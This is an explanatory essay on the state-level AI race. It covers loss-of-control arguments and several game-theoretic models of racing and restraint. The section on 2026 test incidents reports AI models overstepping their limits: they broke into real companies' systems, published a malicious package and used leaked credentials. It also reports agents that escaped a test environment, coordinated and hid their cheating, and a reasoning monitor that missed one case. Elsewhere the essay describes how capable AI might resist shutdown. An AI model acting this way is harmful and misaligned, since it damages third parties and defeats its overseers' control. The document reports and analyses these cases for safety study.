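# The AI race between states: whether competing for more powerful AI can be reconciled with protecting humanity

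## What the AI race is and why it is said to endanger everyone

The AI race is the competition among states, and the firms they back, to build more powerful artificial intelligence before their rivals do. The United States and China are the main contestants. Each expects wealth and military strength from the technology, and each fears what the other might do if it got there first. Many researchers warn that sufficiently powerful AI could escape human control and ruin every country, including the one that built it and those that never joined the race.

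Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Superintelligence (ASI) means AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that many people now expect AGI within a decade and that a few think it has already arrived. They explain that superintelligence might follow quickly because AI that can do AI research helps build AI that does it even better. This loop could speed up into an "intelligence explosion".

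A state that reached superintelligence first might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all others. Some analysts worry that such a system could locate a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers and so neutralize its nuclear deterrent. The political scientist James Fearon doubts this, and thinks countermeasures would work even against a superintelligence. But governments may act on the possibility before experts agree.

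Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop powerful AI systems. Older arms races had no real counterpart to this danger. An army keeps control of its missiles, but a superintelligence outside human control would serve neither the winner nor the loser of the race. Researchers fear a catastrophe that would harm everyone, including those who took no part in the race, and that could go as far as human extinction.

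### How control could fail

Engineers train a modern AI model by adjusting billions of internal numbers until its outputs score well on some measure, rather than by writing its behaviour line by line. The measure is only a stand-in for what they want. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of developers who optimise a model to predict the next word when they want a product that gives accurate and helpful information. The two aims only partly overlap. Researchers also cannot reliably inspect the model to see what it has learned, because they often cannot trace how a given input leads to a given output.

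Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good results, creates a further difficulty. The reward shapes what the system does but does not determine why it does it. Many different goals would produce the same good behaviour in training but lead to different behaviour in new circumstances. Testing may miss this because, as Rendall and colleagues point out, leading models can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes change their behaviour in response.

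The argument that AI could cause a catastrophe, and not just be unreliable, is that a system can usually get further towards any goal with more resources, and can't pursue it at all if somebody switches the system off. A very capable system with a slightly wrong goal would therefore have reason to resist correction and gather power. It would not have to be conscious or hostile to harm people, since it might simply use up things they need. Relying on switching it off is a weak safeguard if it could copy itself across the internet or persuade its operators to leave it running.

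The argument that AI endangers everyone concerns systems more capable than any that researchers have been able to study, and its proponents disagree about how likely the outcome is. Some philosophers hope that a sufficiently intelligent system would arrive at sound moral values by itself, but others dispute this, and a system might recognise such values without acting on them. Rendall and colleagues grant that none of their scenarios is inevitable. They quote Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the evidence in 2023 and found it hard to be "extremely confident" either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. Fearon objects that nobody can usefully define a thing that is by hypothesis beyond our conception. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to picture and still be probable. That seems right, but it does not establish how probable this threat is.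 The case for caution rests more on the size of the possible loss than on any settled estimate of its likelihood.

A race makes the problem worse because building AGI without regard for safety is faster and easier than building it safely, which gives careless competitors an edge. Competitors in a hurry also devote less time and staff to safety research, and secrecy keeps them from sharing what they learn.

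### Break-ins during tests in 2026

In 2026 several developers disclosed that their models had broken into the computers of real organisations during tests. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, examined four such cases in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). In each case a model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of text, a standard security exercise called "capture the flag". The instructions ruled out internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it available.

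In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a package containing malicious code on PyPI, a public website where programmers get most of their add-on software for the Python language. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a security vendor's database. In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it shared the fictional target's name, and attacked it. An unreleased research model broke into outside accounts and stopped once it concluded that they were real. This may have been luck, because when Anthropic re-ran the episode from intermediate points, the model kept attacking in most of the repeats.

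Anthropic at first thought these were honest mistakes, because the models' written reasoning kept referring to a simulation, but it later changed its mind. When its researchers edited the Mythos 5 record to make it clearer that the surroundings were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but still attacked. It stopped only when the evidence became unambiguous. Anthropic attributed the behavior to "biased reasoning", meaning that the models interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue, and to "recklessness" in pursuit of the task. An automated monitor that reads a model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because that reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

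The same assessment also includes mitigating evidence. The models never left the exercise they had been given, and Anthropic found no concealment, no coordination between models and no goal beyond the task. Anthropic had also deliberately switched off the safeguards used in its public products. It scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. In a simulated replay, newer Claude models took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5.

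Meta's Muse Spark model also exploited a security flaw at another company, Gold reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, a CNN story of August 2026. Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies in May. It guessed passwords in one case and used credentials it had found in a public repository in the other two, then stopped when it identified the targets as real companies, according to Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026). Google did not regard this as misalignment, meaning a system pursuing something other than what its makers intend, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026).

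These cases are not independent. Irregular, an outside firm, ran both the Meta and Google tests, and traced both cases to the same fault in its test environments that had exposed Anthropic's models. Irregular also denied that the Meta case involved "a sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action" (ABC7 San Francisco, *Meta says AI model hacked into another company's systems during cybersecurity testing*, 2026). A sandbox is a sealed environment for testing, and this one had been left open. The cases are therefore evidence of what models do when they find a way out, but little evidence of whether they could break out of a properly sealed environment.

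Two other episodes are harder to attribute to that fault. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions online after the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, had deliberately given it internet access. And in July, agents built on OpenAI's models did break out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that about 700 agents took part. They shared messages and worked to hide their cheating, and OpenAI did not learn of the breach until a week later. The coordination and concealment absent from Anthropic's cases have therefore occurred elsewhere in the industry.

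None of this amounts to loss of control in the sense defined above. People found the intrusions, closed the gaps and went on testing. Even the OpenAI agents were only trying to pass the test they had been set. The incidents support the more modest claim that developers cannot yet guarantee what their models will do and sometimes find out late what the models have done. It is unclear from these incidents whether this would lead to something irreversible in far more capable systems.

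### Three contests under one name

People use "the AI race" to mean at least three contests. In the commercial one, firms compete for customers and investment, and governments encourage them for the sake of growth. A country that falls behind loses income and influence, but it can recover.

Another is the race for military uses of AI, including weapons, intelligence analysis, cyberattacks and crisis management. Most of this involves narrow AI, built for particular jobs. The danger is war, because automated forces leave less time for human decisions, and a weaker nuclear power might be tempted to hand its launch decisions to a machine. Such a war could kill enormous numbers of people, though strategists have studied this kind of danger for decades.

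Winning the race to superintelligence can endanger the winner, because a country that built a superintelligence it could not control would share the fate of everyone else. A country can lead the world in chatbots or drones without putting its own survival in doubt. Protecting humanity therefore depends mostly on what happens in the race to superintelligence. This race overlaps with the other two, since much the same firms, chips and models serve all three, and a company chasing revenue may move towards superintelligence without any government having decided that it should. It is disputed whether both powers are in this race, and Rendall and colleagues see little public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence.

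### Two games

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers two simple models of such a contest. The better known is the prisoner's dilemma, which RAND's *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) traces to work at that American research organisation in the 1950s. Two captured partners in crime must each decide separately whether to stay silent or betray the other. In the version below, two states, A and B, decide whether to hold back or race. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's; higher is better.

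| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back too and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by holding back and 2 by racing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both race and get 2, when they could have had 3 by both holding back. Mutual racing is the game's only equilibrium, meaning the only set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. Promises to hold back do not help, because each side would do best by breaking its promise while the other kept its own.

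The trust dilemma, also called the stag hunt, differs only in that a state gains less by racing while its rival holds back than when both hold back.

| Trust dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

A now prefers to hold back if B holds back and to race if B races. There are two equilibria, joint restraint and joint racing, and which one occurs depends on what each state expects the other to do. With these payoffs, A should hold back only if it thinks the chance that B will do so is greater than one half. If the payoff for being left behind is −5 instead of 1, that chance must exceed seven in eight. Two states that both want restraint can therefore still race, only because each fears that the other will.

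Writers disagree about whether the race to superintelligence is a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, uses the first model. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, disputes that choice because a prisoner's dilemma requires racing to be the better move whatever the other side does. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue for the trust dilemma, reasoning that if superintelligence is powerful enough to be worth racing for, it is also dangerous enough that a state that wants to survive should prefer that nobody race.

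The disagreement is about how likely a racing state is to lose control of its AI. If catastrophe counts as 0 for everyone in the first table, and *q* is the chance that a state racing alone loses control, that state's expected payoff falls from 4 to 4(1 − *q*). This is less than the 3 from joint restraint when *q* exceeds one quarter. If a second racer adds nothing to the danger, racing is still the better reply to a rival that races, so the result is a trust dilemma. But a government that puts *q* at 5% expects 3.8 from racing alone, which is more than it gets from joint restraint, so it is in a prisoner's dilemma. These figures are invented, but other figures would also show that two governments facing the same danger can be playing different games because they estimate it differently. The difference matters in practice because in a trust dilemma it may be enough for each side to be able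 to check on the other, while in a prisoner's dilemma something has to change the payoffs, such as a penalty for racing.

Scholars of international relations trace much of the fear behind the AI race to the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to make itself safer make others less safe, so they respond in kind. A government may build data centres only to avoid falling behind, but its rival cannot see that motive and has to allow for the possibility of a bid for dominance. AI is especially prone to this because even experts measure its capabilities badly, whereas planes and missiles can be counted. Rendall and colleagues add that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to start if Americans keep insisting that a race is under way.

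It is unclear whether the race will continue and whether winning it would benefit the winner. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), published by Perry World House, a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, calls the contest "likely to intensify" as AGI comes nearer. But a trust dilemma also has a peaceful equilibrium, and states have sometimes reached it. On the benefits of winning, President Trump says, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The writer Leopold Aschenbrenner argued more carefully in 2024 that a country with a large lead can use part of it to work on making the technology safe. If control fails anyway, the lead will not have helped that country.

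## What game models say about racing and restraint

Whether two rivals face a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma depends on their payoffs, and invented payoffs can produce either game. More detailed models derive the payoffs from quantities that someone could in principle estimate, such as how far one rival is ahead of the other and how dangerous the technology is. This section covers three of these models because they give the players different choices: how many corners to cut, whether to race or pause, and how fast to go at each moment.

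### Cutting corners to win

Most later work builds on a model in *Racing to the precipice* (2013), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability between 0 and some maximum µ, then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

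A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds. The number *e*, called enmity, measures how much a team minds losing. A team doesn't care who wins if *e* = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* = 1.

Suppose everybody knows everybody's capability, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by a gap *D*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can win only by dropping its own safety below *s* − *D*, so winning is worth at most *s* − *D* to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, because the leader's AI succeeds with probability *s* and the runner-up then gets 1 − *e*. The runner-up therefore overtakes only if

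*s* − *D* > (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* > *D*/*e*.

The leader can afford safety of *D*/*e* and no more, or complete safety if *D*/*e* is above 1.

With a gap of 0.2 and *e* = 1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the race ends in disaster 80% of the time. With the same gap and *e* = 0.4, the leader's safety is 0.5 and the chance of disaster falls to 50%. The runner-up would then get 0.3 by overtaking and 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 by conceding, so it has no reason to try to overtake. The technology and the teams' skill are the same in both cases, and the risk falls only because the runner-up minds losing less.

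Armstrong and colleagues give the same result, *D*/*e*, but justify it in only one sentence. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, derive it as a special case of a more general model. They also find that the runner-up's safety is 1 − *e* times the leader's. In the example with *e* = 0.4, the runner-up's safety is 0.3, which equals the leader's safety minus the gap, so their scores are equal.

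When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, a small cut in safety, ε, raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth *es* more than losing. But the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, where *n* is the number of teams, and in those cases the cut adds ε to the chance of disaster. The gain equals the loss at *s* = µ/(*en*), again capped at 1. The table gives the chance of disaster from the published formulas for *e* = 1 and µ = 2.

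| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% |

In this model, more enmity never lowers the risk, and more teams usually raise it. But more teams can lower the risk when skill matters much more than corner-cutting (a high µ) and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then take risks, and a larger field makes a weak winner less likely.

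The effect of information on the risk surprised Armstrong and colleagues. The risk is lowest when teams know nobody's strength, including their own. If each team knows only its own strength, the winner is dangerous only if it is weak, which requires every team to be weak. If everybody's strength is public, the winner can be dangerous whenever the top two teams are close. But private knowledge is not always safer than public knowledge. With two teams, *e* = 0.5 and µ = 0.5, the risk is 78% when strength is private and 67% when it is public.

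*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) similarly finds that when more firms divide a fixed pool of resources, they put more of it into speed and less into safety. The paper also finds that beyond a critical market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has negative expected value for them. Continued racing is therefore poor evidence that competitors expect to benefit.

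The weakest assumption in *Racing to the precipice* is that the highest score always wins. Research involves luck, and a team that cuts its safety may still lose. Emery-Xu and colleagues add a parameter *m*, which they call decisiveness, for how reliably a higher score wins. A lead of 0.2 in the final score wins 55% of the time at *m* = 1, 77% at *m* = 6 and 98% at *m* = 20. Less decisive races are usually safer, since cutting safety does less to improve a team's chance of winning. The result about information also changes, with public capabilities now less dangerous than private ones except in highly decisive races. In the case they plot, the switch comes at *m* = 6. Teams that know nothing are still at least as safe as teams that know their own strength.

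In the *D*/*e* formula, a narrower gap between rivals always makes things worse. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, states can wait to deploy a technology until they understand it better, and a narrower gap can reduce the danger. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is weak, the laggard holds off until it has caught up. If they are very hostile and the laggard is not far behind, it gambles on a risky technology, and the shared danger falls if it catches up. Keeping a bitter rival slightly behind could therefore be safer or more dangerous, depending on whether that rival can wait. The paper also contains cases in which making a risky technology somewhat safer raises the total risk, because states then use it when they would otherwise have chosen something milder.

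### Racing or pausing

Governments seldom choose a safety level on a continuous scale. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can each either race or pause. Racing has a safety level of 0.85, which means a 15% chance of catastrophe if that state wins, while pausing raises safety to 1 but gives up speed.

The outcome depends partly on the capability gap, which is the lead of the stronger state (the "Frontrunner") over the weaker one (the "Laggard"). It also depends on the winner's advantage, *W*, which ranges from 0, where losing safely is as good as winning, to 1, where the winner takes everything. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*. A third factor is the harm from uncontrolled AI, *C*, which falls on both states. If *C* = 5, a catastrophe is five times as bad as a safe win is good.

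The fourth quantity is technological uncertainty, σ. When it is close to zero, the slightest lead guarantees victory. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible. But in their formula one state or the other always wins, so σ measures only uncertainty about which one.

If two equally capable states, A and B, both pause, with *W* = 1, σ = 0.1 and *C* = 5, each has a 50% chance of winning safely, for an expected payoff of 0.50. If A races while B pauses, A's extra speed raises its chance of winning to 82%. But a win by racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, so it is worth only 0.85 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.10, and A's expected payoff is 0.08. B has an 18% chance of a safe win and otherwise faces the 15% risk from A's win, for an expected payoff of −0.43. If both race, the expected payoff for each is −0.33.

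| *C* = 5, equal states | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 0.50, 0.50 | −0.43, 0.08 |
| **A races** | 0.08, −0.43 | −0.33, −0.33 |

This is a trust dilemma, but other values of *C* give other games.

Let *L* be a state's chance of losing when both follow the same policy, and let *k* = (1 − *s*)/σ, which is the speed advantage from racing. A state will pause alongside a pausing rival if

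*C* ≥ *W*/(1 − *s*) × (1 − e^(−*k*)) × *L* − 1,

and will pause even against a racing rival if

*C* ≥ *sW*/(1 − *s*) × (e^*k* − 1) × *L* − 1.

(The e in these two formulas is the mathematical constant 2.718, not enmity.) In the example, *k* is 1.5 and *L* is one half, so the two thresholds are 1.59 and 8.86. The results change considerably if one state has a lead of 0.2, which makes it 88% likely to win when both follow the same policy.

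| Stable outcome | Name in the model | Equal states | Lead of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both race | Preemption | *C* below 1.59 | *C* below 1.35 |
| Both race or both pause | Trust | 1.59 to 8.86 | never |
| Frontrunner pauses, Laggard races | Subversion | never | 1.35 to 3.56 |
| Both pause | Safe Harmony | *C* above 8.86 | *C* above 3.56 |

When the Frontrunner has a clear lead, it has little to gain from recklessness and a lot to lose, while the Laggard is unlikely to win unless it takes the risk. This leads to Subversion. But a clear lead also makes restraint easier to ensure, since a cost of 3.56 is enough to stop both states, compared with 8.86 for equal rivals. A smaller prize has a similar effect. For equal states, lowering *W* to 0.7 reduces the two thresholds to 0.81 and 5.91, and doubling σ reduces them to 0.76 and 2.16.

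Roussel and colleagues place the 15% risk among survey figures that range from a median of about 5% for extinction to 31% for "bad or extremely bad" outcomes. None of these figures estimates the risk if a state races, and the choice among them changes the minimum cost at which a joint pause between equal states is stable. With the speed advantage unchanged, that cost is 6.77 at a 5% risk, 1.59 at 15% and 0.25 at 31%.

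In the published formula, the same 0.15 determines both how dangerous racing is and how much faster it is, so the speed advantage can't stay fixed when the danger changes. Raising that number to 0.31 lowers the threshold for a joint pause to 0.54, but it raises the cost at which a state would pause alone from 8.86 to 22.6, because more reckless racing is also faster and a state that pauses alone is more likely to be left behind. Cutting corners plausibly saves time, but there is no reason to expect this particular exchange rate between danger and speed.

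Roussel and colleagues stress that states act on the cost they perceive, and argue from open letters, polls and government action since 2023 that this perceived cost is rising. That evidence shows growing concern, but it doesn't show how many times worse than a safe win anyone in government considers a catastrophe to be. People may also be more worried because they think catastrophe is more likely, which in the model is a change in *s*, not *C*.

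Governments may also disagree about the danger. If A estimates the harm at 5 and B estimates it at 1, B races whatever A does, and A's best reply is to race as well. When the two are evenly matched, one government's doubt about the danger can be enough to start a race the other did not want. Roussel and colleagues leave differing beliefs for later work.

The model's weakest point is probably its definition of a pause. When both states pause, they still compete and one of them still builds superintelligence, but with no risk. That is closer to slow and perfectly careful development than to a moratorium, and nobody knows how to do it. Suppose instead that a joint pause meant no superintelligence, so that both states got 0 and a state that broke the pause was sure to win. At *C* = 5, breaking it would be worth 0.10, and the trust dilemma above would become a prisoner's dilemma. A joint pause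 would be stable only if the cost exceeded 5.67, and no cost would be high enough to make pausing alone worthwhile.

Abraham and colleagues also find that a country never gains by restraint when its rival races. In their model, the first country to reach AGI gets *A* and the other gets *B*. A careful country has a chance *x*, less than one half, of beating one that races. If either country races, both lose *c*, so a country whose rival is already racing loses nothing more by racing too. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) is greater than *c*, and a trust dilemma when it is smaller. With *A* = 10, *B* = 4 and *x* = 0.3, the dividing line is *c* = 1.2.

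The two models disagree here because Roussel and colleagues assume that the race stops when somebody wins, so a careful winner prevents the catastrophe. Pausing alone can then make sense as a gamble that the state will still finish first, and do so safely. The gamble would be worth much less if a careless rival could finish its own system a year later and lose control of it.

Abraham and colleagues also model a version in which the countries repeatedly choose whether to go slowly or hurry until AGI arrives. While AGI is distant, the returns from ordinary AI progress matter most. If those returns are better when both countries go slowly than when both hurry, each country's threat to hurry if the other does can keep both slow. As AGI gets closer, the final prize matters more and the threat becomes less effective. Restraint is therefore easier to establish early, as long as each country can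 tell when the other speeds up.

### Keeping pace with safety

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model a race that unfolds over time. At every moment, each of two firms chooses a speed of development from 0 to 1, and its capability accumulates. A safety threshold, which represents progress in alignment research and the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. No disaster can happen while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. When it is above, a disaster can strike at any time, and the hazard (the rate at which disasters strike) rises or stays the same as the firm gets further above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

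Each unit of a firm's own capability raises its profit at a proportional rate α, and each unit of its rival's lowers it at a smaller rate β. A firm that races increases its capability at full speed, which is 1, forever, while a firm that paces keeps its capability at the threshold, which rises at speed *g*. If both firms race instead of pacing, their capabilities grow faster by 1 − *g*, so their profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β), but they also face the hazard.

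The hazard may change along the way, so Fudenberg and Koh summarise it as an "effective hazard", the constant hazard under which racing from the threshold would be worth the same as under the actual hazard. Their pacing equilibrium requires an effective hazard of at least (1 − *g*)(α − β). With *g* = 0.5 and α − β = 0.1, the minimum is 0.05, or roughly a 5% chance of disaster a year if time runs in years. Below that minimum, two firms level with each other at the threshold cannot pace for ever, because either could do better by racing, however the other responded.

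Racing stops being an equilibrium at a higher cutoff, (1 − *g*)α. If α is 0.3 and β is 0.2, this cutoff is 0.15.

| Effective hazard, in the example | What can last |
|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | Only racing |
| 0.05 to 0.15 | Racing or pacing |
| Above 0.15 | Only pacing |

The cutoffs differ because a firm loses less when both firms slow down than when it slows down alone. When both slow, each loses growth from its own technology but avoids some of the damage from its rival's, so its net loss is α − β. A firm that slows while its rival races loses the full α. In the example, the hazard must be three times as high for a firm to slow alone as for both to slow together.

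Suppose the hazard is 0.10 everywhere above the threshold and the firms discount future profits at 0.15 a year. Each firm is then worth 10 times its current annual profit if both pace and 6.7 times if both race. Racing is still an equilibrium, even though it lowers each firm's value by a third.

Delay can make restraint unstable even if it would have been stable earlier. Once capability is above the threshold, stopping does not remove the danger until safety catches up, and the firms forgo growth while they wait. With the same numbers, both firms do better to keep racing if catching up would take more than about 3.2 years.

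Faster progress on safety lowers both cutoffs, to 0.02 and 0.06 when *g* is 0.8. It makes racing less attractive by reducing the extra growth that racing brings. Patience also discourages racing, as long as the hazard increases with distance, because a patient firm gives more weight to the worst years. But when the hazard increases in proportion to distance, some levels of danger still make racing an equilibrium however closely safety keeps up.

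The model depends most heavily on its assumptions about the threshold. In the model, both firms know where the threshold is, how fast it moves and what happens above it. Real developers don't know this, as the intrusions of 2026 suggest, and a firm that places the threshold higher than its rival does may think it is pacing while the rival thinks it is racing. The model's threshold also moves at the same speed whatever the firms do, though one reason to slow down is to free people to work on safety.

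The players here are firms, and Fudenberg and Koh say only that the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. One obstacle to applying them is that being ahead in the model brings more profit, but no lead is final. A government that expects whoever is first to gain a decisive strategic advantage has a reason to race that α and β don't capture. On the other hand, governments have more to lose from a disaster than the firms in the model, which lose only their future profits. Fudenberg and Koh point out that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms also cared about the harm to everybody else.

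Cooperation between the firms does not always keep other people safe. With the numbers used here, there is another equilibrium in which the firms take turns at risky development and both earn more than they would by pacing.

### What rivals can see

Laboratories often have stronger models than the ones they have released. Fudenberg and Koh model this by supposing that a new capability becomes visible, and starts to bring profits and risks, only after a fixed lag. A firm that secretly speeds up can then build a lead before its rival can respond. A longer lag allows a larger lead, which the rival can no longer erase by racing once it finds out.

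In the running example, pacing holds for lags of up to about 5.8 years when the hazard is 0.10. The limit falls to about one year at 0.06 and to zero at 0.05. Secrecy does the most damage when the danger is barely great enough to make pacing worthwhile. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could gain from committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance by admitting outside evaluators such as METR, an organisation that tests advanced models.

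This is compatible with the finding in *Racing to the precipice* that information makes a race more dangerous, because the two models involve different kinds of information. Armstrong and colleagues' teams learn how strong their rivals are, and have no understanding with each other to break. A team that discovers it is close behind has a reason to take risks. Fudenberg and Koh's firms learn whether a rival is still keeping to the pace, and the prospect of being seen deters them from leaving it. In practice, an inspector who checks a rival's conduct would probably also learn something about its capabilities, so the two effects may be difficult to separate.

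Even information about firms' conduct can do harm. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), an earlier model, assumes that a firm that stops can never restart, and that the danger comes only from pushing the technology further. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, and both know that both are rational, there is a limit to how far they go, because each knows that if it stops there the other will stop too. In one example, firms whose market shares depend on their technology stop somewhere between 1.9 and 3.5 units of progress. They would stop at 1.0 if they split the market evenly whatever they did.

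That reasoning fails when a rival learns too slowly that a firm has stopped. The firm that stops falls behind while its rival continues, and the danger keeps growing. Racing for ever can then be an equilibrium, in which disaster is certain.

Trust matters as well. Each firm in *Racing to Ruin* may also suspect that its rival is a type that never stops, and the result depends on how strong the suspicion is:

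- With low trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster.
- With intermediate trust, immediate stopping and endless racing are both possible.
- With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race for ever.

Faster detection can weaken restraint at intermediate levels of trust. A firm then loses less by waiting for confirmation that its rival has stopped before stopping itself, and if both wait, neither stops. Stopping at once becomes stable again only when detection is faster still. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore undo restraint that had depended on trust alone.

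### What keeps a race going in each model

The models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Roussel and colleagues are more alike than they look. Roussel and colleagues present a cost of catastrophe, *C*, above 1 as a departure from the earlier work, but much of the difference comes from the units. When both sets of payoffs are on the same scale, enmity *e* equals *W*/(1 + *C*). With a winner-takes-all prize (*W* = 1), a state that puts *C* at 1 has an enmity of one half, and one that puts it at 5 has an enmity of one sixth. In *Racing to the precipice*, a leader with a gap of 0.2 would then have safety of 0.4 in the first case and complete safety in the second. In both models, rivals race when defeat looks bad compared with catastrophe and the contest is close enough for recklessness to change who wins.

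Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model produces racing without assuming that firms fear defeat. Whether firms race depends on how much extra growth racing brings compared with the hazard. Racing persists through the middle range because a firm that slows down alone bears the full loss from doing so. If its rival is level with it, slowing down also doesn't reduce the danger at all, since the hazard depends on whichever firm is furthest ahead. The shared cost in Abraham and colleagues' model works in much the same way.

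Reducing what the loser stands to lose should help in the first two models, by lowering *e* or *W*. In the pacing model, it helps to speed up safety work and to detect a rival's progress sooner. More alarming evidence about AI would favour restraint in all of the models, so long as both sides believed it. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a RAND study that treats the contest as a series of games, similarly finds that accumulating shared risks could create the conditions for cooperation.

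People outside the race may therefore face a hazard that is high by ordinary standards but too low to deter the competitors. In the pacing example, firms that face a 4% hazard will race, and if they continue at that hazard, the chance of disaster passes one half in a little over 17 years.

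## Why the race is expected to continue and intensify

The 2025 Perry World House volume, a joint project with RAND, forecasts that the race for AGI will intensify because it is part of a wider rivalry between the United States and China. Its editors give no date or probability, and leave open whether unbridled competition is inevitable, so the forecast has to be judged by the reasons given for it. Game models can show the conditions under which rivals race, but they mostly take as given the pressures that determine whether those conditions will last.

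### No authority above states

A government can stop firms in its country from gaining an edge by neglecting safety. No higher authority can stop governments from doing the same, a condition that international relations scholars call anarchy. A state that fears a rival's lead can't rely on such an authority for protection, so it has to consider what the rival could do with that lead as well as what the rival currently intends.

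Chatham House, a London policy institute, sees little chance of an enforceable agreement under present conditions. Most international institutions cannot compel a powerful state to do anything. The United States has no incentive to limit its companies by treaty when it could regulate them at home, and China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential models. Chatham House thinks durable rules may come only after a crisis, once politicians have more to lose from inaction than from coordination.

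Anarchy is always present but states do not always race, so it can't be the whole explanation. How much a state has to fear also depends on what a lead would allow its rival to do. James Fearon doubts that AI could neutralize a nuclear deterrent. In the Perry World House volume, he writes that the defender could, for example, use decoys, move its weapons at random and disconnect its systems from networks, while the attacker could never rehearse a disarming strike under real conditions. If Fearon is right, the United States and China could each survive coming second. But Karl Mueller points out in the same volume that a mistaken fear could drive the race just as well as a justified one.

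### The "suicide region"

In the Lowy Institute's *The Nuclear Fallacy* (2026), the finance academic David Tan argues that a state may race to build more powerful AI even if it thinks catastrophe is likely. It would keep the gains for itself if it won, and because a catastrophe would hit everyone, it would suffer the same one if its rival built the AI first. Tan calls the conditions in which this happens the "suicide region".

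The argument comes from a formal model. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considers two states that could each deploy AGI. The first to do so pays a cost *I*. With probability π the system does what its makers intend and produces a prize *V*, of which the other state gets a share *S*. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs each state *D*. The expected payoffs are:

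Leader: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

Follower: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

The catastrophe term, (1 − π)*D*, is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a state compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever *V* exceeds *I*/((1 − 2*S*)π), however large *D* is. But the leader expects to gain overall only if *V* exceeds (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/((1 − *S*)π). The suicide region lies between these two values.

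Suppose the winner takes everything (*S* = 0), the prize is 100, the cost is 10 and the chance of success is one half. Tan's comparison does not include the last column of the table.

| Harm to each state | Deploys first | Rival deploys first | Nobody deploys |
|---|---|---|---|
| *D* = 100 | −10 | −50 | 0 |
| *D* = 200 | −60 | −100 | 0 |

Leading is better than following by 40 in both rows. Doubling the harm expands the suicide region from prizes of 20 to 120 to prizes between 20 and 220. Waiting does not protect a state in Tan's model, whereas under nuclear deterrence a state that holds its fire can expect to survive, so a more destructive war makes it more reluctant to strike first.

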